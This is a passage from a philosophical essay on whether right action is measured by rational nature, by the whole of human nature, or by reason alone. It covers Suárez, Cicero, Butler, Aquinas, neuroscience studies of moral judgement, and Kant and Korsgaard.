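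Sixteenth-century writers met the same difficulty with more public examples. Aquinas says that one should normally return goods left in one's keeping, but not if the owner means to use them against the country. Vázquez treats keeping them against the owner's will as a form of theft, which the commandments already forbid. Cruz Cruz criticizes him for working this way throughout. Vázquez says that natural law is rational nature, but he does not derive a system of duties from it. He takes most of the content from the Ten Commandments, adds some rules about contracts from Roman law, and says, without showing how, that the conclusions follow easily. Suárez is more explicit about the need for reasoning. In a passage quoted by Baciero Ruiz, Suárez divides natural precepts into very general principles, more specific ones that are still evident, such as that one must act justly, and conclusions that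 people reach only by inference. Suárez says that people work out fairly easily that theft is wrong, but need more argument to see that lending at interest is unjust.

Whether an act suits rational nature could be a fact independent of our judgement, even if it takes sound judgement to recognise it. A tailor needs a trained eye to see whether a coat fits, but the fit depends on the coat and the wearer. If "suits rational nature" just meant "is what sound judgement approves of", as a critic may suspect, nature would add nothing to the standard. The comparison with the tailor works only if one can describe the wearer without mentioning how the coat ought to hang. Defenders of rational nature must likewise describe it without already saying how people ought to act. It isn't clear that they can do this for lying, because saying that speech is by nature for expressing what one thinks already states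 most of what is wrong with a lie.

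## The case for human nature as a whole, reason and emotion together

A standard based only on rational nature may be too narrow for human beings, who have bodies and emotions as well as reason. If acts are right because they fit human nature, an act might suit reason and still not suit the person who does it. Critics who argue this way want the standard to be the whole of human nature, which the textbooks call human nature "adequately considered".

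The objection clearly applies to some writing in the tradition. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Ethics*, people form the idea of good as something proper to the rational nature that distinguishes them from other animals. The same article treats the body as "an instrument in the service of the soul", which people should look after only so far as it helps the soul. On that view, a man with a toothache should see a dentist because the pain keeps him from his work and prayers, and it seems odd not to count the pain itself as a reason.

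### Cicero against the Stoics

The Stoics defined the human goal as living in agreement with nature, and their opponents accused them of forgetting most of it. Diogenes Laertius, in *Vitae philosophorum* (1925 edition), reports their reasoning. An animal's first impulse is to preserve itself, because nature has made it dear to itself. Plants live without impulse or sensation. Animals have impulse, so for them living naturally means following it. Human beings also have reason, which "supervenes to shape impulse scientifically", so for them living naturally means living by reason. Zeno of Citium, who founded the school, concluded that life in agreement with nature is the same as a virtuous life. His successors disagreed about whose nature he meant. Cleanthes thought it was only the nature of the universe, while Chrysippus included human nature. One of the school's definitions of good is the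 natural perfection of a rational being "qua rational", or considered simply as rational. On this view, health and freedom from pain were not goods. The Stoics called them "preferred", meaning worth taking but no part of happiness.

In the fourth book of *De Finibus*, Cicero defends an older view against Cato, who speaks for the Stoics. On this view, a human being consists of mind and body, and the mind ranks higher. Both sides start from an animal's attachment to itself. Cicero argues that an animal is attached to its whole constitution, so the human goal should include a sound body, and he asks at what point the Stoics left this out. He says Chrysippus classed human beings among the creatures whose principal part is the mind, but then defined their goal as if they were nothing but mind. Cicero adds that virtue alone would not satisfy even a creature without a body, because a pure mind would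 still want to go on existing and to be free from pain, or from whatever corresponds to pain in a mind.

Cicero imagines a vine that has the skill of tending vines within itself. That skill would presumably rank itself above the roots and leaves, but it would still look after them, because that is its purpose. Cicero thinks reason has the same place in a human being. Unlike a stalk of corn, which can lose its blade once the ear has formed, a child who learns to reason still has eyes and a stomach.

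The Stoics could answer that they had not forgotten the body. According to Diogenes Laertius, one of them defined the goal of life as acting with good reason in selecting what is natural, and food and health are among the things a wise person selects. What matters is selecting well, and whether one gets what one selected is partly luck. A mother who promptly takes her feverish son to hospital has acted well even if he dies. Cicero objects that this gives people two goals, one for choosing and another for happiness, and that nobody would have a reason to choose health carefully if having it made no difference to how well life goes.

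Cicero is persuasive about happiness, since hardly anyone would say that the mother's life is going as well as before. But his argument is about the chief good, or what a complete human life contains, and it doesn't settle what makes an act right. Health could be part of the life people should aim for without being the standard for whether they act rightly in pursuing it. In the fifth book, the speaker for Cicero's older view says that reason is the ruling power of the mind and defines virtue as the perfection of reason. The ancient whole-nature view therefore already puts reason in charge, and it disagrees with the Stoics about how much of human nature reason should look after.

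### Butler's watch

Joseph Butler (1692–1752) gives a fuller account of how reason and emotion fit together. He was preacher at the Rolls Chapel, attached to the London equity courts, and published fifteen of his sermons in 1726. He added a preface in the second edition of 1729, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Joseph Butler's Moral Philosophy*.

In the preface, Butler compares human nature to a watch. Someone who had only seen the parts of a watch laid out separately could know each one exactly and still have no idea what a watch is. In the same way, a list of human appetites, emotions and the power of reflection does not describe human nature. One also has to know how these parts relate to one another, and the most important relation is "the Supremacy of Reflection or Conscience". Butler adds that human nature is suited to virtue even though people often behave badly,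 just as watches are for telling the time even though they go wrong. Unlike watches, he says, people are agents and have to answer for being out of order.

The second and third sermons explain what sort of supremacy this is. Butler distinguishes three senses of "natural". In the first, any impulse human beings have is natural, so anger and affection for one's children are equally natural, even when they conflict. In the second, the strongest impulse is natural, which makes a good deal of vice natural. Neither sense provides a standard for action. In the third, which is Butler's own, an act is natural when it agrees with the whole human constitution, including the ranking of its parts.

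Butler illustrates the third sense with a baited trap. An animal that follows the bait into the trap and dies has acted on its strongest appetite, and nothing in its nature opposed this. A man who sees that the trap will kill him and goes in for the bait anyway has also acted on his strongest appetite, but Butler calls his act unnatural because it goes against a reasonable concern for his own life. That concern is superior in kind to a passing appetite, even when it is weaker. Butler thinks conscience is superior to the other motives in the same way, and he compares this to civil government. A mob can overpower a magistrate without acquiring the right to give his orders, and envy can likewise overpower conscience without acquiring its authority.

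Butler gives two reasons for believing this. First, judging and directing the other motives is part of what conscience is, but not part of what hunger is. Second, the alternative has absurd consequences. If motives differed only in strength, a man who murdered his father because rage was his strongest motive would be acting as naturally as one who looked after his father. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because someone can issue directions without having any authority. The second persuades only those who already think the murder is unnatural. That may have been enough for Butler, whose general strategy, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Joseph Butler (1692—1752)*, was to accept received morality and religion and defend them against people who think they can disregard them.

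In a dissertation on virtue published in 1736, Butler says that the moral faculty, or conscience, seems to include both a sentiment of the understanding and a perception of the heart. Catholic writers disagreed about the role of feeling. The Catholic Encyclopedia describes conscience as a practical judgement of reason, not an obscure feeling. But Mausbach reports in *Catholic Moral Teaching* that the medieval Franciscan Bonaventure based conscience on the affective powers, those of feeling and desire, while Aquinas put reason first and the will second.

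Butler also argues, in his fifth sermon, that reason alone is not a sufficient motive to virtue in a creature like man, and that people also need compassion and other affections. For example, parents who relied on reason alone to get up and feed a baby at night would probably sometimes fail to do it.

### Aquinas on feelings as free subjects

In I-II 58.2, Aquinas rejects Socrates' view that moral virtue is nothing more than knowing what to do. He uses a comparison from Aristotle's *Politics*. A healthy hand moves as soon as its owner decides to move it, as a slave obeys a master. Emotions are more like free subjects, who have some right to resist, so reason rules them politically rather than despotically. For example, a man who has concluded that the spider on the wall is harmless may still be unable to sleep in the room. Acting well therefore requires well-ordered emotions as well as sound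 reasoning, and for Aquinas moral virtues such as courage and temperance provide that order.

In I-II 24.3, Aquinas asks whether emotion makes a good act better or worse. The Stoics held that emotion always makes the act worse. Aquinas agrees about disordered emotions, but he uses "passion" for any movement of the sensitive appetite. In the previous article, he had said that the disagreement with the Stoics is mostly about words. He argues that human good is rooted in reason and is more complete the more of the human being it involves. It is better to will something good and do it than only to will it, and it is better still to feel drawn to it as well.

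In his reply to the first objection, he adds that an emotion's effect depends on whether it comes before or after the judgement. An emotion that comes before the judgement clouds it and makes the act less good, so helping someone because one has judged that he needs it is better than helping out of mere pity. An emotion that follows the judgement can make the act better. Sometimes a person wills something so strongly that the feelings follow, and they are then a sign of how much he wants it. Sometimes he chooses to let himself be moved so that he will act more readily. A tired nurse might do this by thinking about a patient's children before going in to speak to them.

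Aquinas may undervalue quick reactions here. A woman who jumps without thinking into a canal to save a drowning child seems to act no less well than one who deliberates first. A defender could say that years of good judgement have trained her pity, so that it no longer clouds her judgement. This is plausible and agrees with what Aquinas says about virtue elsewhere, but he does not make the point in this article.

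Pope calls Aquinas's natural law "rational" but not "rationalist", because badly disposed appetites distort moral reasoning itself. An envious man on a promotion panel may find real faults in his rival's file and think he is only being thorough. This account seems circular, since right reason needs right desire, and right desire is desire that agrees with reason. Aquinas avoids the circle in 19.3, where reason first grasps the end, and desire for that end then keeps reasoning about means on course. Similarly, he replies in 94.2 that inclinations belong to natural law so far as reason rules them. Emotion therefore contributes to the goodness of an act, but only through its relation to reason.

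### Whether "rational nature" left anything out

In sections 48 to 50 of his encyclical *Veritatis Splendor* (1993), John Paul II argues that the person who acts is soul and body together. He bases this on the Church's teaching that the rational soul is the form of the body. On this account, breaking a man's arm injures the man himself, not just something he uses. John Paul II was responding to the view that the body is raw material, with no moral meaning until someone freely decides what to do with it.

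John Paul II also rejects the opposite mistake of reading moral rules directly from biology. He says the duty to respect human life rests on the dignity of the person and not simply on the natural inclination to stay alive. He sees natural law as a rational order by which people direct their lives, including the use of their bodies. Pope suspects that the unity is less complete than it sounds, because John Paul II elsewhere limited evolutionary science to the body, which leaves the soul, the core of the person, outside the reach of science.

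Defenders of rational nature can accept nearly all of this. They can reply that they usually mean the nature of a rational animal, including its body, so Cicero's complaint does not apply to them. It may still apply to Vázquez, who adds the qualification "insofar as it is rational", and it applies to any account that treats the body only as an instrument. On such an account, working an employee sixteen hours a day is wrong only because exhaustion interferes with thought and prayer.

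The reply also creates a problem, because if "rational nature" covers everything that belongs to a rational animal, it covers spite and bad temper as well.

### Which feelings count

If every natural feeling belonged to the standard, envy and cruelty would belong to it too, since children feel envy without being taught and some enjoy pulling the legs off insects. A defender of the whole of human nature therefore has to choose which feelings count. Choosing on the basis of another feeling would raise the question of whether to trust that feeling. But if people use reason to choose, it seems that an act is right when reason approves of it, and that the appeal to the whole of human nature adds nothing.

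The selection problem also arises for feelings that are not obviously bad. Pope describes loyalty to one's own group and sexual attraction as proclivities that exist before any moral choice. Group loyalty can become ordered patriotism or xenophobia, and sexual attraction can become marital love or promiscuity. Pope says people should interpret such proclivities in light of a more fundamental inclination to the good. This is probably right, but it seems to restate the problem, since a xenophobe also thinks he is pursuing something good.

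Butler first answers that human beings have no natural appetite for evil as such. In the first sermon he says that nobody loves injustice or treachery for its own sake, but people are willing to be treacherous to get the money or position they want. He analyses envy in the same way. Emulation is the desire to equal or surpass others, which he considers natural. Envy is the desire to do so by bringing them down. A runner who trains harder because her friend is faster is emulating her, while one who hides her friend's shoes is envious.

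This explains envy rather well but is less convincing for cruelty. Butler has to say that people wish others harm only out of rivalry or resentment, and that does not seem true of someone who torments a stranger for fun. Even with envy, his account only shifts the selection to the means, since someone still has to judge which ways of getting ahead are acceptable.

Butler's second answer is that conscience selects. Because he includes feeling in conscience, he can deny that the selection is left to pure reason. But consciences differ. In the second sermon (Project Canterbury text), he admits "some small diversity amongst mankind" about moral good and evil, and says that people agree less about the standard of their inward nature than about the shape of the human body. He adds that even the body's shape has no exact standard, yet we understand one another when we talk about it.

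The comparison helps us recognize that someone has no conscience at all, much as we can recognize a missing leg without an exact definition of the human figure, but it doesn't help when two people with working consciences disagree. Pope quotes John Noonan's observation that Catholic ethics once permitted slavery and required the persecution of heretics. Many of the persecutors presumably had clear consciences. Butler, who names superstition among the things that can mislead a fair-minded person, would say that it had corrupted their judgement, but we would need some measure other than their own consciences to know that. Elizabeth Anscombe complained in 1958 that Butler seemed not to know that a man's conscience may tell him to do the vilest things.

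Aquinas accepts that reason selects among human inclinations. He never claimed that an inclination belongs to natural law merely because people have it, so the existence of cruelty is no objection to his view. He treats cruelty as excess in punishing, and punishment has a proper use (II-II 159). He calls delight in another's pain, regardless of any fault, savagery, and compares it to the behaviour of wild beasts. His idea of human nature therefore already includes a standard of what human beings should be like, since without one he could not call something human beings do inhuman.

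Mausbach says that for Aquinas, reason is the proximate standard of right action, but we must use it to investigate human nature, including our "true needs" and "sound inclinations". A whole-nature theory still needs a way to tell which needs are true and which inclinations are sound without already assuming the moral verdict.

In *The Science of Ethics*, Cronin (1909), a priest who taught ethics in Dublin, proposes that an act is good if it agrees with the natural ends of the human appetites. He thinks we can discover these ends by observation, as a physiologist discovers what an organ is for. When appetites conflict, he ranks them by the breadth of their objects. The appetite for nourishment concerns only one's own body, the senses extend to whatever is present to them, and reason extends to anything past, present or future. The will ranks highest because it is the appetite that depends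 on reason. He holds that all the appetites are subordinate to the good of the whole person, but that the lower ones have a value of their own.

Cronin's treatment of drink and anaesthetics shows how the ranking works. He holds that getting drunk is wrong because it suspends the intellect for an unnecessary and momentary pleasure. Taking ether before an amputation suspends the intellect more completely, but he permits it because it serves a lasting good of the person. He even permits unconsciousness for the removal of a small disfigurement. This view improves on treating the body as an instrument, since it allows a purely bodily good to justify briefly suspending reason.

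The ranking by breadth is harder to defend. Curiosity extends to everything that exists and a woman's love for her daughter to only one person, but it would be perverse to conclude that she should finish reading an article before answering her daughter's scream. Cronin can say that the good of the whole person decides such cases, but then breadth doesn't decide them. His empirical method also has trouble with cruelty, because observing what people want doesn't show which of their wants have a natural end and which are perversions of one.

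One could also select feelings by whether they can exist together. Envy makes a man miserable at his friend's success, so it interferes with friendship, which he also wants. This test excludes many vices without assuming that they are wrong, and it probably explains part of what people mean by a disordered life. But it would not exclude the cruelty of a raiding clan whose members were affectionate at home, merciless to outsiders, and felt no conflict between the two. To condemn them, one has to consider the outsiders, and the raiders' emotional harmony gives no reason to do that.

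None of these answers makes emotion a standard in its own right, but the selection problem does not show that only reason matters. A treasurer may decide how to spend a household's money, but her approval does not make a budget good. A good budget has to meet the needs of the people in the house, one of whom may need a wheelchair. Reason could likewise be the power that judges, while the needs of the whole human being are part of what it has to get right. This is close to Aquinas's view and to Cicero's comparison with the vine. It is consistent with the critics' point that a human being is more than a mind, but not with the claim that emotion and reason are joint standards of equal rank.

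### Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex

Some people think neuroscience has strengthened the case for emotion. The best-known evidence is a 2007 *Nature* study by Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues. They tested six patients with damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes that is important for emotion. Such patients usually keep their general intelligence and can still state moral rules, but they show little compassion, shame or guilt. The researchers compared the six with twelve patients who had damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve people with no brain damage.

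Every participant read 50 short scenarios and answered yes or no to whether they would do the act described. Eighteen scenarios had no moral content. Eleven were moral but "impersonal", and 21 were "personal", meaning the act involved direct and emotionally vivid harm. In one of the personal scenarios, people are hiding from enemy soldiers who will kill them all if they hear a baby crying, and the question is whether to smother the baby.

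The groups gave similar answers to the non-moral and impersonal scenarios, and to eight personal ones on which normal participants readily agreed. They differed on the remaining 13, the "high-conflict" scenarios, in which the harm would usually save more people. The patients with ventromedial damage were more likely than either comparison group to approve of the harm in these scenarios. The researchers described these answers as utilitarian, since the patients seemed to accept a serious harm for a better total outcome. They concluded that emotion is necessary for normal judgement in such dilemmas, though not for moral judgement in general.

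Later critics questioned both how the patients' answers were described and how they were explained. Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel argued in *Nature* in 2008 that Koenigs and his colleagues had not sorted their scenarios by whether each one really set a utilitarian answer against a non-utilitarian one, so a "yes" need not show a utilitarian outlook. Koenigs's team defended their interpretation in a reply. Jorge Moll and Ricardo de Oliveira-Souza pointed to a different study from 2007, in which patients with similar damage played the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The patients refused unfair offers more often than other people, which looks more like anger than a lack of emotion. The damage may therefore weaken particular feelings, such as compassion, and leave others intact or less restrained.

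Another difficulty comes from a 2010 study by Young and colleagues, in which patients with this damage judged failed attempts to harm someone, such as an attempted poisoning, more leniently than other people did. These patients may respond less to a person's intentions, and their answers to the dilemmas may be only one effect of this. The original study had six patients, so it is also hard to know how widely the result applies. Still, it seems fairly secure that damage to this region changes some moral judgements and that altered emotion is part of the reason.

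Even if the original interpretation is completely right, it does not show that emotion sets the standard. The study measured how people answer the scenarios, not whether their answers are correct. A reader who thinks that smothering the baby is wrong will say that the patients have lost the ability to see something, while one who thinks it is right will say that they have lost a bias. Both views fit the study's data, so choosing between them requires a separate moral argument about the baby.

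Similarly, damage to the retina changes people's judgements about colour, but it does not follow that healthy people should choose paint colours by consulting their retinas. Someone who holds, on other grounds, that moral facts depend on human feelings could fit the study into that view. But the results fit Aquinas's view equally well. He says that disordered appetites distort moral reasoning, so he would expect people with altered emotions to judge some cases differently. The evidence counts mainly against the view that a person could lose all compassion and still judge exactly as before.

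### A father who feels no affection

The first section mentioned a father who judges correctly what he owes his son, and does it, but feels nothing for him. Suppose the boy is eight. His father cooks for him, takes him to swimming lessons, sits through parents' evenings and asks sensible questions about school. When the boy is away for a week, his father does not miss him.

A defender of rational nature can find more to criticize here than first appears. Children need affection, and an eight-year-old can usually tell whether his father enjoys his company, so reason requires the father to provide warmth as well as swimming lessons. But on this account, the father's affection matters only because of its effect on the boy. If the father acted so well that his son never suspected anything, something would still seem wrong. The defender could reply that the boy has been misled about something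 important, as Ana was about her novel, and that this is also contrary to reason.

Suppose the son is now thirty, has learned the truth from his father and has accepted it, so that nobody is still misled or neglected. The father has still spent thirty years without enjoying his child, and most people would think he has missed one of the main goods of being a parent. This is Cicero's point about the chief good, and it holds even if the father never did anything wrong. For Butler, too, parental affection is part of the human constitution, so its absence is a defect, like a missing spring in a watch.

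In I-II 26.4, Aquinas says that to love someone is to will good to that person. The father constantly wills his son's good, so he loves him in the sense that belongs to the will and lacks only the emotion. By the principle in 24.3, his acts are good and would be better if he also felt drawn to them. Kant is more critical of sympathy as a motive, but for Aquinas the father's care would be no less creditable if he came to have these feelings.

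Whether the father is to blame depends on how he came to feel nothing and on what he does about it. If he has been severely depressed since his son was born, he hasn't chosen his condition and can't end it by deciding to. Aquinas compares emotions to free subjects, and nobody can simply order himself to be fond of someone. But he can influence his emotions by getting treatment, or by spending an afternoon with the boy without planning anything useful. If he sees that something is missing and refuses to try, the refusal is voluntary, and it is fair to blame him for it. He is also partly responsible for his lack of feeling if he spent years avoiding the child because babies bored him.

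Compare him with a mother who adores her diabetic daughter but skips the insulin injections because she can't bear to hear her cry. Her affection is natural, strong and sincere, but she is doing something badly wrong, and a child would be worse off with her than with the father. The two cases suggest that affection is part of being a good parent, but that a parent has to use reason to decide what to do. The mother's tenderness gives her a reason to hold her daughter's hand during the injection, and perhaps to ask the doctor about a pump, but not to skip the insulin.

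## Kant's case for reason without human nature

Aquinas, Butler and the Jesuits all base the standard of right action on human nature, though they disagree about which part of it sets the standard. Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) rejects this approach in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), arguing that reason alone sets the standard and that a principle resting on facts about human beings is not a moral law. References such as 4:389 give the volume and page of the standard German edition of Kant's works.

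### Why duty cannot come from what human beings are like

Like Suárez, Kant uses lying as an example. At 4:389 he says that the command not to lie holds for every rational being, so an angel or a Martian who could understand it would have no right to ignore it. The reason lying is wrong therefore can't be something peculiar to human beings or to their circumstances. The argument, which he completes at 4:425, goes roughly like this:

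1. A moral law is unconditional. It tells people what to do whatever they happen to want.
2. An unconditional law must hold for every being that can act on a law, which means every rational being.
3. We learn only from experience what human beings in particular are like, and other rational beings may be different.
4. So a principle that depends on what human beings are like is not a moral law.

Kant holds that no moral law can come from human feelings or propensities, or even from any tendency that might be peculiar to human reason. These can supply only a *maxim*, his word for the principle a person actually acts on.

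Kant does not base duty even on happiness, though he accepts that all human beings want to be happy and says that this aim belongs to their essence (4:415–416). He thinks that only advice follows from this aim, whereas a natural-law writer would expect some duty to follow. "Look after your health if you want to be happy" is a *hypothetical imperative*, because it depends on an end the listener has, even though every listener has it. A *categorical imperative* does not depend on any such end.

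A scholastic would probably object to step 2. A rule could be inescapable for human beings without applying to Martians, since nobody can stop being human. Vázquez would also object to step 3, because he thought that what it is to be human could not have been different.

Kant has a better argument at 4:432–433. He says that if a law comes from anything other than a person's own will, the person needs some interest in obeying it, and the law then binds only people who have that interest. He calls the alternative *autonomy*, where a rational being is subject only to laws that its own reason makes for itself and for all other rational beings. This gives God a smaller role than Suárez wanted. According to the translator's notes, Kant allows that God may announce the moral law and attach penalties to it, but holds that only the being under the obligation can be the law's author.

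Defenders of natural law can deny that any extra interest is necessary, since they hold that people already have a reason to pursue what is good for them. But a woman can agree that learning Greek would be good for her and still see no duty to learn it. Kant is right that natural-law writers have to explain how a good becomes a duty, and Suárez and Rickaby both needed a lawgiver to explain it.

Kant also thinks that adding other motives weakens moral teaching. He says the philosopher Johann Georg Sulzer had asked him why doctrines of virtue achieve so little even when they convince people. Kant answered that teachers collect motives from everywhere to strengthen their teaching, and so ruin it (4:411). For example, a boy who hears that lying is wrong and that liars get caught may conclude that he can lie when nobody will find out.

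### Rational nature as an end in itself

Kant holds that the moral law cannot take its content from human nature, so he first tries to derive that content from the idea of a law. The result is the formula of universal law, which requires people to act only on maxims they can also will as laws for everyone. Suppose a man borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing he can't. If everyone in difficulty did this, nobody would believe such promises, so he cannot will his maxim as a universal law (4:422).

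At 4:428 Kant looks for an end that could support a categorical imperative. Such an end would need absolute worth, meaning worth that does not depend on anyone's wanting it. The things people desire don't qualify, because a loaf would be worth nothing if nobody were ever hungry. The desires themselves don't qualify either, since they are sources of need, and Kant claims that every rational being would wish to be free of them. Beings without reason have worth only as means. This leaves rational beings, whom he calls persons. Each of us necessarily thinks of his own existence as an end in itself, and every other rational being does so "on the same rational ground". Kant concludes that rational nature is an end in itself for everyone.

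The *humanity formula* at 4:429 requires us to use humanity, in ourselves or in anyone else, always at the same time as an end and never merely as a means. "Humanity" here means the capacity to set ends and find means to them, as the translator's notes explain, rather than the human species, so the formula doesn't reintroduce human nature.

The word "merely" matters, because people use one another as means all the time. A passenger uses a bus driver to get to work, but the driver has agreed to drive. The lender in Kant's example has not agreed to give his money away, and he could not share the borrower's purpose. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The value of autonomy and the foundations of ethics* says that the formula requires at least the possibility of rational consent from everyone an action affects. This requirement clearly explains what is wrong when Ben tells Ana that her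 dull novel is wonderful. Even if the lie does her no harm, she can't consent to it, because it works only if she doesn't know about it.

The argument at 4:428 is incomplete, because ruling out the other candidates shows only that rational beings have absolute worth *if* anything does. Kant also admits in a footnote that his claim about every other rational being is a postulate, which he promises to support in the last part of the book.

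### Korsgaard's reconstruction

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher at Harvard, tried to fill this gap in 1986. Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, restates the argument, which works back from the value of our ends to the value of the person who sets them:

1. A rational being can't decide to pursue an end without taking it to be good.
2. Most of our ends are things we happen to want, and these are not good in themselves.
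3. So we must think that our choosing them rationally makes them good.
4. The power of rational choice is therefore the condition of all value, and must itself have unconditional value.
5. Other people have the same power, so we must value it in them too.

A retired man might practise the cello for two hours a day even though there is no need for another cellist. Korsgaard would say that if he still thinks the practice is worth doing, he is treating his own choice as enough to make it so, and is treating himself as someone who matters.

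Critics most often reject step 4. In *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?*, Ridge quotes Korsgaard's original claim that rational nature must be unconditionally valuable to be the condition of all other value. But a condition of value need not be valuable, and a source of value need not have the value it gives, just as a chess federation can make someone a grandmaster without being one.

Korsgaard now says she doesn't need the general claim. In her view, to value a person just is to treat that person's choices and interests as worth serving. The cellist treats his own interests this way only because they are his, so he already values himself. This answers the objection about conditions, but it doesn't show that he is right to value himself.

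The first two steps are also open to doubt. Kahn (2013), in *The Guise of the Objectively Good*, argues that agents do not necessarily represent their ends as objectively good. Someone finishing a bag of crisps may want them without thinking that eating them is objectively good. A realist about value, who thinks some things are good whatever anyone chooses, would reject step 2 and say that the cellist chose music because it was already worth playing. *The Value of Humanity* points out that Korsgaard relies heavily on her separate arguments against realism.

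A reader may ask at step 5 why the cellist could not value only his own power of choice. Korsgaard accepts that a person might value his own intelligence and not care about anybody else's, but she thinks humanity is more like citizenship. If I claim a vote because I am a citizen, I can't deny that your citizenship gives you one. Likewise, a person who claims his choices deserve respect because he is a rational being has to accept the same claim from other rational beings.

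The comparison works only if a person claims that his ends count because he is a rational being. A king does not base his claim to rule on being a citizen, and an egoist may say that his ends count because they are his. To rule out the egoist's claim, Korsgaard needs Kant's premise that everyone's claim has the same rational ground, which Kant left as a postulate.

Kant may not have intended Korsgaard's argument. Timmermann (2006), in *Value without regress*, denies that 4:428 traces value back to an unconditioned source. He reads the passage as a survey of candidates for an objective end, and he denies that Kant thinks persons are special because they confer value on what they choose. If so, the objections to Korsgaard do not refute Kant's own position, but Kant also lacks her explanation of why only rational beings qualify as objective ends.

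### Two meanings of "rational nature"

Kant and the scholastics both make rational nature central. The scholastics see it as a nature that can be more or less complete, and they call an act good if it suits that nature, while Kant sees it as a capacity that limits how anyone may treat the beings who have it. At 4:431 he calls it the "supreme limiting condition" on everyone's freedom of action.

The owner is difficult to fit into Vázquez's account of theft. Kant's approach helps because he can start with the owner, whose consent the thief has ignored, without having to consider the thief's own development.

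The contrast is not complete, because Kant also says that people must develop their talents, not merely avoid damaging humanity in themselves (4:430). Scholars disagree about what the end in itself is. One proposal is that all rational capacity is an end in itself, while only a good will is good without qualification. Dean, in *Glasgow's Conception of Kantian Humanity*, replies that little evidence shows Kant separated moral status from goodness in this way. If humanity meant a good will, it would be something a person achieves, and Kant would be closer to the scholastics. But then a swindler might seem to have no claim to respect. Korsgaard notes that Kant avoids this conclusion because he holds that we can never be certain of anyone's basic moral character.

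### Whether the standard is empty

A standard for all rational beings may give human beings very little guidance. Hegel made the best-known version of this complaint, often called the charge of empty formalism. He argued that the universal law formula can show that theft is inconsistent with property but cannot show that there should be any property. The humanity formula is open to a similar complaint. It requires us to respect beings who set ends, but the idea of such a being does not imply that it eats, falls ill or spends years as a child.

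Bachour (2014) thinks the charge applies to a common reading of Kant that concentrates on the *Groundwork* and the universal law formula. The translator's notes support him. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant lists sixteen ethical duties and bases only one, the duty to help others, on anything like universal law. He derives the other fifteen from the humanity formula.

In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant says that everyone has a duty to adopt two ends, their own perfection and the happiness of others. He denies that anyone has a duty to pursue their own happiness or other people's perfection. People inevitably want their own happiness, so it makes no sense to command them to pursue it. Another person's perfection consists in setting ends by his own idea of duty, and nobody can do that for him. The two duties Kant accepts leave plenty of room for judgement. A nurse can know by reason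 that she should develop her abilities, for example, but not whether she should learn Portuguese or take a course in wound care.

Kant also says at 6:217 that moral philosophy often has to consider "the particular nature of human beings", which we know only from experience, to see what follows from its universal principles. Elizondo argues in *Taking Metaphysics Seriously* that this passage and 4:389, which may seem to conflict, belong to different stages. The *Groundwork* establishes the first principle, which has to be free of anything empirical. The later book applies that principle to human beings to arrive at particular duties. For instance, human beings act through their bodies, so a principle that protects their agency has to protect their control of their bodies. Elizondo compares this with Kant's physics, in which general principles about any object of experience yield laws of mechanics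 only once we add the empirical concept of matter.

This is a good answer to the charge that Kant's ethics has no content. Accepting it means granting that reason alone doesn't produce a list of human duties, which Kant never needed to deny.

### Whether the standard is cold

In the *Groundwork*, Kant says that helping people because one enjoys making them happy is right and deserves praise, but has no moral worth. This and his remark about wishing to be free of inclinations suggest he would see nothing missing in the father who does everything he owes his son but feels nothing for him.

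Kant's later work treats natural feeling more favorably. The translator quotes a passage from his book on religion in which he calls natural inclinations good in themselves and says that trying to root them out would be harmful. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (6:456–457), he says that sharing another person's sadness or joy is not in itself a duty, but taking an active part in what happens to him is. We therefore have an indirect duty to cultivate our natural compassion and use it to help us do so. He adds that people should not avoid sickrooms or debtors' prisons to spare themselves painful feelings. A man who stops visiting his sister in hospital because it upsets him fails in this duty, even if he pays her bills.

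Kant also says that nature gave us sympathy to do what the thought of duty alone might not accomplish. This fits awkwardly with his reply to Sulzer that adding other motives to duty spoils moral teaching. The most plausible reconciliation is that sympathy may help someone do his duty but must not be the reason it is his duty. Compassion also helps people notice what others need, which respect for the moral law can't do by itself.

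The father therefore has a duty to try to feel more for his son. But Kant values the feeling mainly as a means, so he has less to say about a father who already notices and does everything the boy needs. Aquinas and Cicero can count the missing affection as a loss in itself. Kant can say that the father should not be complacent, since few people are so reliable without affection, but this doesn't explain why the father's lack of affection is sad.

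### Whether human nature comes back into the standard

Kant can let facts about human beings shape their duties without making human nature part of the standard of right action, as long as those facts are used only to apply the standard. Similarly, a judge who has to divide an estate equally among a dead man's children needs to know how many children he had to apply the principle of equal shares, but that number is not part of the principle.

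Elizondo thinks that human nature has this second role in Kant. The pure principle even determines which facts matter, which are those that bear on our functioning as rational beings. For example, it matters that people rely on one another's testimony, because they can't reason well if others keep deceiving them. The brain structures behind this reliance don't matter in themselves.

This works well for the duty to help others. The principle could be that rational beings should help one another pursue their ends when they need help. It would apply to angels too, even if they never needed help. Hunger and illness determine what help people need, without explaining why anyone should give it.

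Other arguments are harder to treat this way. At 4:422 Kant objects to suicide from self-love because the natural function of this feeling is to further life. He also says that people should develop their talents partly because these are "given" to them for all sorts of purposes. According to the translator's notes, he later condemns lying as a misuse of one's capacity to communicate, which is very close to Aquinas's view that words are naturally signs of thought. In these arguments, natural purposes seem to help explain why an act is wrong. Korsgaard says that Kant resorts to such arguments when he discusses duties to oneself. She suggests replacing them with the idea that people should keep themselves fit for their role as moral legislators, just as a voter should not turn up drunk at the polls. This preserves the duty to develop one's talents, but she doesn't defend Kant's ban on suicide.

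Pain is a more serious difficulty. Suppose a woman with advanced dementia has an infected tooth and will never again make a plan. If only facts that bear on rational functioning count, it is hard to explain why anyone should treat her. A Kantian can say that when she could still choose, she would have wanted to be treated, but a baby who will die before learning to speak has never chosen anything. In both cases the pain seems to be the reason to help.

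Korsgaard's later view can account for this. She says that when we pursue what is good for us, we claim that it matters because we are beings for whom things can be good or bad, not only because we are rational. Other animals are such beings too, so she concludes that they are ends in themselves. On this view, the needs of a living body matter morally in their own right, which is a large part of what Cicero wanted from the Stoics. But she also gives up Kant's claim that only rational nature is an end in itself. Appealing to need doesn't make every human inclination part of the standard, since the baby's pain gives us a reason to act and a bully's enjoyment of that pain would not.

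## The case for starting from basic goods instead of human nature

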